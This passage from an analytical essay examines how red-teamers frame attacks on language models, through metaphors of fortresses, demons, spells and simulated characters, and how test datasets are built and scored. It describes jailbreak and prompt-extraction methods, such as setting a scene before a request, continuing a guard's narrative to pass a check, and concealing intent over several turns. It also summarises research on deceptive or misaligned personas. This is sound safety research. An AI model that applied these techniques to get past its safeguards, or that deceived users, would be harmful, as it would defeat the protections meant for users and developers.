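The table has no heading for a demon either. The closest heading is the deity, but both of its entries are doubtful. P20's "invoking GPT-3" could be ordinary programmers' language. P19 was describing other people, who borrowed ideas and patterns from religious services when they messed around with models, and they could have done that without treating the model as a god. A deity and a demon also put the tester in opposite positions, because a worshipper asks a superior for help, while a summoner in folklore calls up something dangerous and makes it obey.

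The demon in the paper's title comes from P19, who described summoning in two stages. The first prompts call something up by setting the task or describing the scene. Only then does the tester "will it to do something". He contrasted this with giving a command before establishing the task, and added that no analogy would fit perfectly. The word "bind" appears in the title and in the heading above his remark, but not in his explanation. It suggests secure control, whereas "will it" sounds more like an effort that may not succeed.

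P19's order of events implies that the opening text affects what kind of thing answers, and therefore what later requests can achieve. A researcher could test this by making the same request with and without a scene before it. Someone who thought of the model as a fortress would have no reason to expect a difference, unless the scene happened to hide the request from a guard.

It also implies a different test of success. Inie and colleagues write that professional testers looked for ways a model failed, while hobbyists often wanted it to obey. One bad reply is enough to show a failure, but someone who wants obedience needs the model to keep following directions, and would be disappointed if it produced one forbidden sentence and then refused again.

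P19 liked talk of magic because it reminded him how little he understood, and people have long compared AI to alchemy as a similar call for humility. *Enchanted Determinism* (Campolo and Crawford, 2020) traces the comparison to a 1961 lecture series at MIT, where the computer scientist John McCarthy argued that the supposed differences between human and machine tasks were illusory. Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus replied that such researchers should risk obscurity until they succeeded, as an alchemist trying to make gold did. Hubert Dreyfus developed the comparison in a 1965 report, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*. Decades later, Ali Rahimi of Google used "alchemy" to describe researchers' failure to understand why certain models work, much like P19's use of "magic".

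Campolo and Crawford coined "enchanted determinism" for talk that presents AI systems as beyond scientific explanation and yet accurate enough to classify and predict people. They argue that such talk shields the systems' creators from accountability, because it is hard to blame anyone for a system that nobody understands. Thomasen and Kellen (2025), in *Smoke & Mirrors*, report the same criticism, that talk of magic obscures developers' responsibility. According to the blog Making Science Public (2026), the enchantment was partly deliberate, since companies and their executives chose images that mixed alchemy with algorithms.

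P19 was explaining what a joke among friends did for his own judgement, while these critics are describing what similar language does for companies in public, so they do not refute him. But part of their objection also applies to red-teaming. If a chatbot that gives a dangerous answer is a demon, the obvious person to blame is whoever summoned it, and the company that trained the model and sold access to it is overlooked. The fortress metaphor at least implies a builder who could be held responsible. In *Is the AI spell-casting metaphor harmful or helpful?*, Willison describes realising during a Twitter debate about the question that the implications also depend on the kind of magic people imagine.

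It is unclear how many of the 28 testers thought this way. The published quotations about spells, demons, summoning, potions and religious services all come from P19, and the first version of the paper also relied on him heavily. Adding P20, the three people who suggested scrying, alchemy and spellcasting as names for the activity, and the artist who suggested *Promptmancer* makes six people at most, and fewer if P19 was one of the three. Magic may have been more common than the quotations suggest, because Inie heard far more than she could print and described it to Dolan as a consistent way of filling gaps in understanding. On the published evidence, though, the paper's title uses a minority metaphor, and one about getting around walls would have been more representative.

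### What the methods of attack imply

The testers' methods are indirect evidence of how they saw the model. Inie and colleagues collected 190 passages about strategies and 134 about tools, and sorted the methods into five categories: language, rhetoric, possible worlds, fictionalizing and stratagems. The researchers named these categories themselves, as they did the metaphors.

Language strategies change the form of a prompt, and they treat the model as a computer that processes symbols. Rhetorical strategies treat it as a listener who might be persuaded or distracted. Possible-worlds and fictionalizing strategies both suggest a storyteller. Possible-worlds strategies describe a world with different ethics or physics, while fictionalizing strategies rely on genres and characters that the model already has material for. Many stratagems depend on knowing how models work as machines, or how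 one model differs from another, but some involve asking the model itself for advice.

These categories have little to do with walls, but they need not contradict the fortress metaphor, which describes the obstacle, while the strategies are ways of dealing with it. P17 combined the two in an example, recalling a system whose developer used a written description of a vigilant guard as a security barrier. An attacker noticed that the description was also the beginning of a story, and got past the check by continuing it. P17 said that, for the model, the check was "nothing more than a narrative that it continued".

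The storyteller is arguably the most informative of these metaphors. *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* (2025) recommends the related metaphor of role-play, proposed by Shanahan and colleagues, as one that uses everyday psychological words but is precise about what is distinctive in language models. An actor can play a murderer without wanting to kill anyone. Similarly, a tester who gets a threatening speech from a model has learned that it can produce that role, but nothing yet about what it "really" wants. The captive metaphor makes it easy to confuse the two, because it suggests that the character who appears when the model stops following its rules is the true one.

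Still, people can use a method without believing the theory that seems to go with it. P24 told a model that he was trying to do the right thing, and commented, "Maybe it's reverse psychology. Anyway, it seems to have worked." P14 wrote to models like a professor giving an assignment, with correct spelling and capital letters. He gave a statistical reason. People speculated, he said, that bad questions on the internet tend to attract bad answers, and that a model trained on that text repeats the pattern. An observer who saw only his prompts would probably have mistaken his care for respect toward a listener.

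### One guessing game, four metaphors

A worked example can show what difference a metaphor might make if a tester followed it consistently. The example is only an illustration, because nobody in the study tested a model under these four descriptions.

Pfister and colleagues run a public version of the "marmalade" guessing game, called Gandalf, and have released 279,000 attacks that players sent to it. *Foundation Model Self-Play* (2025) quotes the standing instruction given to the model in the game's harder levels: "your job is to guard a secret word". Additional checks examine the model's inputs and outputs. The game's developers therefore also mix metaphors, addressing the model as a guard and then surrounding it with checks that serve as walls.

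Suppose a tester asks for the word, and the model replies, "I can't reveal it, but it goes very well on toast."

A tester who thinks of the model as a fortress sees a gap in its defences. Whatever checks the replies evidently looks for the word and lets descriptions through, so the tester next tries to find out what other forms of the information can pass. The attack succeeds if the word, or enough to identify it, gets out even once, because that shows the defences can be beaten. The tester will probably recommend a second filter that looks for hints. Pfister and colleagues would call this defence in depth, and they found that combining several defences does help.

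If the tester pictures a person, the same reply seems to come from a friendly employee who wants to help but has been told not to. The tester's next move is to be pleasant and ask for a little more, hoping the employee will give in. This metaphor can mislead because a person who gives in usually reveals the real secret, whereas a model can appear to give in but state the wrong word. It might announce that the word is "marzipan", for example, so the tester needs to check the answer. The natural fix is to tell the model that giving hints counts as revealing the word.

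A tester who thinks of demons believes the first message has summoned the wrong character, a coy quizmaster, and that arguing with it is a waste of time. The tester starts again with a different scene, hoping to summon a less secretive character, and only then asks for the word. The tester judges success less by a single slip than by whether the new character keeps obeying. On this view, the developer should fix the game by preventing players from setting the scene, perhaps by accepting only guesses and replying only "right" or "wrong". Pfister and colleagues found that restricting what an application will do is an effective defence, though their finding does not depend on the demon metaphor.

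In the landscape metaphor, toast is higher ground than a flat refusal. The tester keeps most of the message, changes one part, compares the replies and records each step. One success reveals only one weak point, so the tester also tries similar wordings to see how large the weak area is. A suitable measure is the number of attempts a successful attacker needs, which Pfister and colleagues call attacks per exploit. The developer could respond by testing whole families of similar prompts after each change, or by ending a session after several suspicious messages, before an attacker has time to explore.

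The rules can determine which of these approaches is possible. In the version that *Foundation Model Self-Play* describes, the attacker sends one message, receives one reply and has to guess the word from that. The attacker has no time to win anybody's confidence and, within a single round, no slope to climb. A summoner would have to fit the scene and the command into the same message. An organiser who chose this format for convenience would favour some ways of thinking about the model over others, probably without intending to.

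All four testers also assume that the model has the word. The developer could instead keep "marmalade" in an ordinary program that compares each guess with the answer, and let the model handle only the conversation. Then no prompt could extract the word from the model, whichever metaphor the tester used. P13 made a similar point about prompt injection when he said that, without a fix, there were some applications "that you shouldn't build".

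## Practitioners' essays on spells, alchemy and simulated characters

Many of the interviewed testers were finding words for their work as they spoke. Other practitioners and researchers wrote essays for each other and had time to choose and defend their metaphors. It is therefore fair to judge these metaphors more strictly, in particular by whether they predict how a model will behave or only describe what using one feels like.

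### The argument over spells

On 5 October 2022, eight weeks before ChatGPT's release, the software developer Simon Willison wrote about an argument he'd had on Twitter that morning. For some weeks he had been telling other programmers that writing prompts was like casting spells. A programming language has a specification that defines what each command does, but people writing prompts have to try fragments, keep the ones that work and see what happens when they combine them. For instance, people had found that adding "Trending on artstation" to a request made the image generator Stable Diffusion produce better pictures, and nobody could say exactly why. Willison also liked the warning in the comparison, since fiction is full of wizards who lose control of forces they don't understand.

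The objection was that the public would take "magic" to mean that nobody could ever understand these systems. Willison largely accepted this. He cited Jon Evans, who had argued in 2015 that people who see technology as magic may demand that it solve social problems it can't. He decided to keep talking about spells with engineers and to look for a better metaphor for everyone else. In the same post he called GPT-3 a "stochastic parrot", capable only of predicting the next word. That metaphor errs in the other direction by encouraging people to expect too little.

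Choosing a metaphor to suit the audience is sensible, but the spell metaphor can mislead engineers too. Someone who believes that nobody can know why a fragment works may not check whether it works at all. A researcher could check by generating many pictures with and without the ArtStation phrase and asking people to rate them blind. The spell metaphor describes what prompting feels like well, but it predicts very little, including how this test would turn out.

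Malefyt and Artz (2026) come closer to a prediction in *The Magical Power of Words in Large Language Models*. They draw on anthropological theories of magic as a positive force to argue that language models require "ritualistic linguistic precision" instead of technical commands. If so, small changes in wording should matter even when the meaning stays the same. They often do. But many different prompts may produce the same answer, while a ritual usually has one correct form.

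Making Science Public describes work by Lupetti and Murray-Rust, who worry that enchantment, besides confusing the public, leads to misplaced trust and hides risks, exploited workers and environmental harm. They don't want designers to get rid of enchantment, though. They classify design choices by whether each one makes a system seem more or less magical, so that designers can choose deliberately.

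### The older charge of alchemy

Machine-learning researchers had already argued about whether their field was a kind of magic. In December 2017 Ali Rahimi of Google received an award at NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, for an earlier paper with Ben Recht. "Machine learning has become alchemy," he told the audience, as Synced (2017) reported. He meant that researchers increasingly relied on tricks that worked but that they barely understood.

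In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, Yann LeCun, who worked at Facebook, called the comparison to alchemy insulting and, more importantly, wrong. He agreed that understanding was good, but thought inventing new methods and even new tricks was also a proper goal. He wrote that engineers have almost always built things before anyone had a theory of them. Rahimi answered in *Response to Yann LeCun* that more theory for its own sake would not help. He thought the problem was teaching, and wanted simple experiments and simple theorems because the field's work "looks like magic" to a newcomer.

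LeCun and Rahimi disagreed less than the word "insulting" suggests. LeCun was defending the use of methods that nobody could yet explain. Rahimi wanted researchers to find out which parts of a method made it effective, but his reply did not ask anyone to stop using such methods. Bownds (2018) reproduces a *Science* article in which Rahimi recommends ablation studies, where researchers remove one component of a system at a time and see what changes. In the same article, François Chollet of Google complains that people choose settings for their models by "folklore and magic spells".

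Red-teamers can run ablation studies too. An outsider can't retrain a company's model, but can delete one sentence from a successful attack and retry it enough times to account for variation in the replies. Testing a collection of jailbreaks this way would show a developer which part of each prompt mattered, information that a screenshot doesn't provide. Rahimi used "alchemy" for a condition he wanted his field to leave behind, while P19 used it as a cheerful reminder of his own ignorance. A tester who shares P19's view still has a reason to do the experiments.

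Windows on Theory's *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018) offers a better comparison for red-teaming than alchemy, which is early cryptography. Its author, who teaches cryptography, often compares the subject to alchemy before Claude Shannon, and later Diffie and Hellman, gave cryptography a theory. Before then, the best evidence that a cipher was safe was usually that nobody had broken it yet. Developers of language models are in much the same position. If a red team finds nothing in a week, the model may be secure, or the team may have tried the wrong things.

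The alchemy label has persisted. According to VentureBeat's *Even OpenAI's Ilya Sutskever calls deep learning alchemy*, LeCun was still objecting to it years later, when he defended "bona fide engineering and empirical science" against people who put too much faith in theory. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* makes a milder version of Rahimi's complaint, saying that shaping a model's character, which the company does itself, is "more of an art than a science".

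### Two kinds of demon

In October 2014 Elon Musk told an audience at MIT that "with artificial intelligence we are summoning the demon". He compared developers to the man in stories who is sure he can control the demon with a pentagram and holy water. The demon stood for a powerful future machine that Musk warned people would lose control of.

Testers usually meant something much more modest by their magical terms. Inter Human Agreement, a newsletter by one of the researchers on the interview study, published a short glossary of these terms, apparently in early 2023. To "summon" was to change the characteristics of a model's output. A "demon" was a character the user perceived in the output that differed from the initial style and was somehow interesting. An "incantation" was a small piece of a prompt. One speaker talked of trying to "summon a demon within GPT-3 and bind it".

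The glossary also suggests that magical terms were more common in the interviews than the published paper shows. The researcher had expected to hear them only from a small, separate community, and was surprised when research directors, security professionals and machine-learning experts used them unprompted. The quotations have no participant numbers, and a couple come from outside the study, so readers can't tell how many participants used the terms.

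The essay argues, unusually, that magical language prevents anthropomorphism. Participants often called a model "stubborn" and then hurried to add that they knew it wasn't really. "The demon told me to do it" needs no such disclaimer because it is plainly absurd. The writer admits, however, that demons in stories have motives and are often cleverer and more manipulative than the people who summon them. This weakens the argument considerably, because a tester who "could not bind ChatGPT to my will" is still describing a contest of wills, only with a nonhuman opponent.

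The metaphor is also compatible with holding the company responsible. In the essay, the model's creator is to blame if an ordinary user meets a toxic "demon" straight away, but someone who pursues one relentlessly bears more of the responsibility. This is a reasonable way to rank bug reports, though it works equally well without the metaphor.

Word choice may again depend on the audience. In *All the demons hiding in your AIs… ranked!*, Pollak says he tells some people that his project with the AI researcher Murray Shanahan is about the "depth psychology" of language models, and tells others that it is closer to demonology.

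### Models that produce characters

Some writers meant "summoning" almost literally. A pseudonymous writer called janus published the essay *Simulators* in September 2022, and Astral Codex Ten's *Janus Simulators* explained it to a wider audience the following January. Janus argued that models like GPT were simulators, which continue a text plausibly and in doing so produce whatever characters the text calls for. The essay distinguished them from the AIs that earlier writers on AI safety had imagined, which pursue goals on their own, follow orders or answer questions.

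Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, explain how a prompt selects the character a language model plays. The model computes *P*(*w*ₙ₊₁ | *w*₁ … *w*ₙ), the probability of each possible next token (a word or part of a word) given all the tokens so far. A program picks one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. If the text begins by describing a helpful assistant, the likely continuation is what such an assistant would say. The user's messages also become part of the text, so they can extend or overwrite the original description and thereby change the character.

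Shanahan and his co-authors think "role-play" is slightly misleading, because an actor knows the part in advance, while the model is more like an improviser who has not settled on one. They prefer to say that the model maintains a superposition, meaning a range of characters that fit the conversation so far, some more probable than others.

They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. The model says it has thought of an object, and the player asks yes-or-no questions, then gives up and asks for the answer. If the player regenerates that last reply, the model will sometimes name a different object that also fits all the earlier answers. A person who had chosen an object could not do this. The metaphor thus yields a prediction that anyone with a regenerate button can test. They report no figures, and they note that a model could avoid the effect by recording its choice in a hidden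 monologue. Many newer models do write hidden reasoning before they answer, so a tester would need to know whether that reasoning carries over from one turn to the next.

The same idea leads to a method for sorting false answers. When the tester regenerates the reply, a model that is making something up should give widely varying answers, while one that has learned a falsehood should repeat it fairly consistently. A model playing a deceiver could also answer consistently, but its answers should change with the listener. In one imagined example, a chatbot plays a dishonest car dealer. One buyer knows the car's mileage but not its age, and another knows its age but not its mileage. A tester who plays both buyers in separate conversations can catch the lies by comparing the dealer's answers.

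This is useful to a red-teamer who has apparently extracted a model's hidden instructions. Ten different versions would suggest that the model invented them, while matching versions would be better evidence of a leak, though not proof.

On this account, there is no "true authentic voice" underneath the characters for a jailbreak to reveal. Shanahan and colleagues don't find this very reassuring, because a user tricked by a chatbot into sending real money gets little comfort from learning that it was only playing a role. They also limit their claims to base models, which have learned to predict text but have not been trained further as assistants. They say it is unclear how well the metaphor applies to models with that further training, which are the ones most people test.

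### The Waluigi effect

Cleo Nardo drew a much bolder conclusion from simulator theory in *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)*, published in March 2023 and named after Luigi's mischievous counterpart in Nintendo's Mario games. Nardo proposed that training a model to have a desirable property makes it easier to get the exact opposite out of it. Texts that state a rule often go on to show someone breaking it, and stories with a hero usually have a villain. Once a model has a detailed description of a character, describing the reverse takes little extra information.

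Nardo also conjectured that a long enough conversation should end up with the bad character and stay with it. A rude reply rules out a character who is always polite, but a polite reply doesn't rule out a rude character, who could be pretending.

Commenters found a gap in the mathematics. Suppose the good character always replies A, the bad one replies A or B with equal probability, and the two are equally likely at the start. Each A then doubles the odds in favour of the good character. After ten As in a row, the chance that the bad one is present has fallen to 1 in 1,025. At the start, the chance that a B will ever appear is at most one half, however long the conversation lasts.

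Others defended the conjecture by pointing out that a model can process only a limited amount of text at once. If it processes only the last ten replies, the bad character's probability can't fall below 1 in 1,025, and each reply has at least a 1 in 2,050 chance of being a B. If the bad character stops pretending after giving a B, the change is permanent. It is also certain to happen eventually, though it takes about 2,000 replies on average. For a model that processes the last twenty replies, it would take about two million. Nardo accepted that the objection might be right and that the change was not inevitable, since a model could also get stuck in other ways, such as repeating one word forever.

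Nardo's evidence for the theory was weaker than the argument for it. Nardo observed that Microsoft's Bing chatbot had turned rude in published conversations and had never turned polite again. But people publish these conversations because the chatbot was rude, and they are less likely to share ones in which it became polite again. Nardo also treated a successful jailbreak as good evidence for the theory, but it showed only that a tester who believed in simulated characters could find an attack. A tester with another theory might have found the same attack, and Nardo did not compare the two.

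Nardo also claimed that training on human ratings would not remove deceptive characters, because they would behave well while people were rating them. A commenter asked how such training could strengthen a bad character whose replies were identical to the good one's. *Thoughts on the Waluigi Effect*, from September 2023, narrowed the claim further, arguing that training for a simple property should not make its opposite easier to produce if both are already in the training data.

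### Evidence from 2026

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) of Anthropic apply the idea to finished assistants. They propose that a model first learns to simulate many characters and that later training refines one of them, the Assistant. Training the model on a particular answer should then make the Assistant more like a character who would give that answer.

The best example Marks and his co-authors give is an experiment by Betley and colleagues, who trained models to slip security flaws into code. The models went on to express a desire to harm humans in conversations unrelated to programming. When researchers changed the training requests to ask openly for insecure code, this wider effect disappeared. The code was the same, but someone who writes bad code on request is a different character from someone who does it secretly. But other researchers had already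 published the results, so Marks and his co-authors were explaining known facts.

Research on models' internal activity also supports the idea. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) compared this activity across many characters and found that, in several models, the characters differed mainly in how similar they were to the default Assistant. Marks and his co-authors report that the same axis of difference exists in base models, which have not been trained as assistants, and that emotional conversations can move a model away from the Assistant's usual position. So the text of a conversation can change which character answers, much as P19 said of summoning. This partly supports Nardo's worry about long conversations, but a model can drift away from the Assistant without becoming its opposite.

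The characters are recognisable from their text but not very distinct. *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* (2026) collected 145,090 posts and comments from models that had been given personas. Using only the text, a classifier picked the right persona out of 43 in 32.6% of cases, against 2.3% by chance. Models also differed in how far they adapted to their personas, with Gemma among the most adaptable and Qwen the least. A prompt does select a character, but testers shouldn't assume that the same prompt works equally well in every model.

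*The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) found that models trained as assistants could recognise when they were producing their own text, while base models could not. The paper interprets this as recognition of the Assistant, which has a special place among the characters a model can simulate.

Marks and his co-authors describe an experiment that suggests the Assistant influences more than its own lines. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in which a user was about to flip a coin. Heads meant a harmless probability problem and tails meant a harmful task. A pure simulator completing the user's words should have treated the coin as fair, but Claude gave heads a probability of 88% and tails 1%. Over many versions of the test, the base model typically gave each about 50%. A tester who steps outside the Assistant's role may therefore find that the Assistant's preferences still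 affect the reply.

Some attacks don't fit the theory easily. Zou and colleagues used an automated search to find strings of near-gibberish that made models comply with harmful requests. It is hard to imagine a character whom such strings would persuade. Marks and colleagues suggest that the strings exploit a bug that makes the model portray the Assistant badly. This may be true, but the theory becomes hard to refute if any awkward result can be put down to a bad portrayal. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) points out a related problem, that researchers use "persona" vaguely. It proposes defining a persona as whatever stays constant across one speaker's texts, such as traits, values and style, so that persona and situation together predict behaviour. Without a limit like this, a tester could explain every surprising reply by inventing a new character.

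### Whether to describe models as people

In *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, Lujain Ibrahim and Myra Cheng analysed hundreds of thousands of research articles and found that describing language models in human terms was common and becoming more so. They regard the habit as automatic, even among experts, and object to it mainly because it limits what researchers think of trying. For example, researchers may assume that a model has to reason in ordinary language, or that tests designed for people are the right tests for it. Similarly, a red-teamer who pictured the model as a person would be unlikely to try the gibberish attacks.

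Metaphor is hard to avoid altogether. Windows on Theory's *Metaphors for AI, and why I don’t like them* (2023) concedes that metaphors can help people understand new things, and notes that people once called the digital computer an "electronic brain". It also quotes Alan Turing, who explained computation in 1936 by describing a person writing symbols on squared paper, so the comparison between people and computing machines predates digital computers.

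Shanahan and his co-authors defend using some human terms because the precise alternatives are often clumsy and hard to follow. They propose attributing beliefs and wishes to the character, not the model. In *Large Language Models*, Shanahan adds that the obstacles to speaking more literally of a model's beliefs are not permanent, though he still advises caution. These essays argue from examples, and experiments are needed to find out whether human wording changes what testers do.

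Marks and his co-authors go further and recommend reasoning about the Assistant the way one would reason about a person, because they think this leads to better predictions. Suppose a developer wants a model to keep its hidden instructions secret when a user asks about them. The developer could train the model to answer that it doesn't know, or that it can't say. Both answers keep the secret equally well, but the first is a lie, and Marks and his co-authors predict that training on it would make the Assistant more willing to lie about other things. A developer could test this by training one copy of a model on each answer and comparing how honest the two copies are afterwards.

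## People who build test datasets: red-teaming as search or as detection

Some testers build datasets of prompts or conversations meant to bring out harmful behaviour, and seldom write attacks one at a time. They use software to send each dataset to one model after another. Other people then reuse the dataset to compare models or check whether a fix has worked, so many people's tests can miss whatever a popular dataset leaves out.

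Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed 22 people who create or reuse test datasets, for 40 to 60 minutes each. They talked about search spaces, coverage and labels, and their language had little in common with that of testers who describe their work as summoning demons.

### Who the researchers interviewed

The researchers looked for red-teaming datasets on Hugging Face and Papers with Code, two websites where people share AI data and code, and found 107 suitable people who had created or reused them. They ranked them by how often others had downloaded, bookmarked or cited their work, then invited 76, starting from the top. Of the 22 who accepted, twelve had created a dataset and ten had reused one. All had a background in computer science, and 15 were PhD students. Only three worked in industry, although 16 of those invited did.

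These people publish their work, and other researchers use it. The selection also left out projects on security exploits and program code. Including them might well have revealed more ways of thinking about red-teaming than the two that follow.

### A space too large to cover

Twenty of the 22 participants treated red-teaming as a search. P6 called it "a very hard exploration problem", because the space to explore contains every possible text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible 20-token prompts. Most are gibberish, but nobody could try more than a tiny fraction of the rest.

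*Against The Achilles' Heel* (2024), a survey of red-teaming methods, breaks such a search into a state space, a goal and an operation. In the guessing game, the state space would be every message a player could type. The goal would be a reply containing "marmalade", and the operation might be to change one word of the last message. This is close to the landscape metaphor, except that someone building a dataset wants to find many peaks, not the quickest way up one.

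P11 wanted to cover "the whole space of possible queries". Nobody can test every query, so testers sort prompts into kinds and count the kinds. *T-MAP* (2026), an automated method, uses a grid of risk categories and attack styles and tries to find a strong attack for each square. P09 in the earlier interviews by Inie and colleagues had described a similar grid. Coverage then depends on which categories the grid's maker chose. P19 considered his dataset representative because it had examples from every category in a published list of risks, but having those examples doesn't show whether the list left something out. P3 thought no dataset could be called representative, because new kinds of attack would keep appearing.

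The other two participants, P16 and P21, treated red-teaming as detecting inappropriate content. P16 tried to make chatbots contradict themselves within a conversation. P21 studied an online forum whose users discussed how to "tame" a social chatbot, and looked for attempts to make it produce hate speech. In this approach, somebody first decides what counts as harmful and labels examples accordingly. The tester then measures how well a detection method agrees with the labels.

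### What the measures can hide

People who thought of the work as a search judged it mainly by attack success rate, coverage and diversity. P22 added efficiency, because every query to a commercial model costs money. P6, P11, P17 and P19 pointed out that high coverage means little if many prompts differ by only a few words.

Suppose Ana and Ben each send 100 attacks to the same chatbot. They use a grid of 25 squares, each pairing one of five risks with one of five styles of attack. Ana succeeds 80 times, but 70 of those attacks are rewordings of one request and the other ten are rewordings of another. Ben succeeds 30 times, twice in each of 15 squares.

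| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks, out of 100 | 80 | 30 |
| Attack success rate | 80% | 30% |
| Squares with at least one success | 2 of 25 | 15 of 25 |
| Coverage | 8% | 60% |
| Diversity of the successes | 0.22 | 0.97 |

Diversity here is the chance that two randomly chosen successful attacks come from different squares. Ana's 80 successes form 3,160 pairs, of which 700 (70 × 10) combine her two requests, so her diversity is 700 ÷ 3,160, or 0.22. Ben's 30 successes form 435 pairs, of which 420 combine different squares, so his diversity is 0.97.

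Ana's dataset scores much better than Ben's on success rate. But if the developer fixes the two weaknesses she found, her success rate falls to zero and the chatbot looks safe, even though at least 13 of the weaknesses Ben found remain.

Researchers measure the diversity of attacks in several ways. *PersonaTeaming* (2026) uses 1 minus Self-BLEU, a score for how much the prompts overlap in wording, so a reworded request can count as new. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) converts each attack into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then averages the distances between attacks with the same goal. This should detect rewordings better, though it depends on how well the numbers capture meaning.

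Real methods can resemble Ana's. *OpenRT* (2026) tested many automated attacks and found one that succeeded 97.5% of the time against GPT-5.2 with a diversity score of only 0.174, while a more varied method succeeded 11% of the time. It also gave a diversity score close to zero to Rainbow Teaming, which its inventors designed to find varied failures. Either Rainbow Teaming worked badly in this test or the score didn't measure the kind of variety it produces.

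Widely used datasets have the same problem. AdvBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, has 520 items, but *HarmBench* (2024) counted only 58 distinct behaviours. *Intent Laundering* (Golchin and Wetter, 2026) compared every pair of items. At a similarity threshold of 0.85, only about 11% of AdvBench's items had no near match, compared with nearly 94% in an equally large sample of school mathematics problems. A model that has learned to refuse a few dozen kinds of request could therefore do very well on all 520 items.

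The detection approach uses precision, recall and the F1 score. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) also recommends these metrics for red-teaming exercises. Suppose 30 of the replies to Ben's 100 attacks are harmful, and a classifier flags 40 replies, 24 of which are harmful. Precision is the share of flagged replies that are harmful, 24 ÷ 40 = 0.6. Recall is the share of harmful replies that the classifier flagged, 24 ÷ 30 = 0.8. The F1 score combines them as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which gives 0.69 here and is high only when both are high.

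Duplicates can inflate F1 too. A classifier that recognised only the larger group of Ana's successes, with no false alarms, would have a precision of 1, a recall of 70 ÷ 80 and an F1 of 0.93, even though it missed one of her two kinds of failure completely.

Search also depends on detection, since a judge's mistakes change the measured success rate. If Ben had let the classifier score his attacks, he would have reported a success rate of 40% instead of 30%. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives the expected measured rate as TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α), where α is the true success rate, TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR is the share of failures that it mistakes for successes. In one example, attacks succeed half the time against each of two models, and the judge is right about 80% of the replies from each.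 Because the judge makes different kinds of mistake on the two models, the measured success rate is 46% for one and 60% for the other.

The definition of an attempt matters at least as much. Chouldechova and colleagues examine a published comparison in which one attack method scored 89% when the best of 392 replies to each request was counted, and another scored 31% with a single reply to each. A request with a 1% chance of working on each try has about a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries, so the comparison is weak evidence of which method is better. They add that much red-teaming is meant to find examples of failure, not to measure anything.

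### What this community rewards

Many of the early jailbreakers took pleasure in finding the right words. P8, a postdoctoral researcher in the dataset study, however, was unimpressed by research on attacks because he found "it is all about rewriting prompts". He said he didn't dislike the work but, given his background in machine learning, felt that it "does not contribute much in terms of technology". He placed more value on improving how models are trained. P19 complained that many attacks worked only in narrow cases, and wanted methods that could find and fix problems on a large scale.

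Alvarado Garcia and colleagues connect these preferences with what machine-learning researchers generally value, such as performance, efficiency and novelty. P8's remark is one person's opinion, but he presumably knows what the field rewards, since the researchers listed him because other people used or cited his work. A clever prompt would have made a weak research paper, even if it might have made him popular on Twitter in 2022.

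The same incentives favour reusing old datasets. P16 picked one because earlier papers had used it, which allowed a fair comparison with their results. This makes sense for each paper, but it keeps repetitive datasets in use. P2 noticed that many AdvBench prompts differed only superficially but still took prompts from it, partly because there were few alternatives at the time. He mostly chose requests for illegal advice, which he considered more serious than fake news about celebrities. Anyone who reused his selection would adopt that judgement, probably without knowing he had made it.

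### One message, and no particular user

Nineteen of the 22 participants tested models with single messages. One likely reason is that conversations make the search much larger, since ten possible messages at each of five turns give 100,000 different conversations. But single-message tests miss some failures. P20 found that a model could refuse an open request and then comply after a longer conversation that concealed the request's purpose. The researchers also cite work by Singhania and colleagues, in which some models were 71% more vulnerable after five turns in English.

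Context was often missing as well. P17, who did his research outside his home country, could not decide whether prompts about smoking cannabis were harmful, because the two countries had different laws. P18 described asking a model whether long phone use would affect his eyesight. In English it warned him sarcastically that he would ruin his eyes, and in Chinese it encouraged him to carry on without worrying. Both answers are poor, but how much harm they do depends on who is asking, such as an anxious teenager or someone with an eye disease. The participants rarely designed tests for particular groups of users, and none had worked with experts from outside computer science on red-teaming specifically.

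P1 was an exception. He first asked what the application was for, because testing an insurance company's assistant would need different data from testing something else. In general, people who built their own datasets or collected real conversations thought more about context than people who reused existing datasets, who mostly treated red-teaming as a technical task.

The researchers partly blame the search view for these omissions, and recommend designing tests around particular communities and situations instead of searching an undefined space. This is good advice, but it is compatible with the search view. A tester could search for conversations in which a homework tutor gives bad advice to a distressed 14-year-old, which is a smaller and better chosen space. Search also isn't limited to single messages. *DREAM* (2025) describes its system as a "stateful search engine", meaning that it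 uses what it learned in earlier steps to choose the next one. Both participants who favoured detection tested whole conversations, but probably more because of their subjects than because of that preference, since a chatbot can only contradict its earlier replies in a conversation with several turns.

### Does training explain the difference?

Alvarado Garcia and colleagues conclude that people's training shaped how they understood red-teaming. The researchers trace the search view to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trying actions and receiving rewards, and the detection view to natural language processing, which has a long tradition of classifying text.

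Their own participant list gives this only limited support. Of the 20 people in the search group, just two (P6 and P11) named reinforcement learning as their area of expertise, and two more (P1 and P8) named machine learning. Most of the others described themselves as specialists in language models, safety or security. Five of the 22 participants named NLP, and three of them (P5, P17 and P19) were in the search group.

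The other half of the claim has some support. Both people in the detection group named NLP, and if the researchers had picked two participants at random, the chance that both would be among the five who named NLP was about 4%. But this is not a proper test, because the researchers knew the participants' backgrounds when they sorted them into groups. Short descriptions of expertise can also leave out relevant experience. P17 listed data augmentation and NLP, for example, but had used reinforcement learning in a drug-discovery project.

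The two groups also overlap. P21 placed his team's work "in between" hate-speech detection and the search for jailbreaks. P16 described red-teaming as using one language model to attack another, which sounds like a search with an unusual goal. Their projects may explain their views better than their training does, because someone who studies hate speech needs a definition of it, whatever their training. The search view may also have spread through published papers. A newcomer who reads that good work has a high success rate and wide coverage can learn to think in those terms without any training in reinforcement learning.

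Following the same people across projects would help separate these explanations. If P21 moved from hate speech to automated attacks and began to talk about coverage, that would suggest the project matters more than the training.

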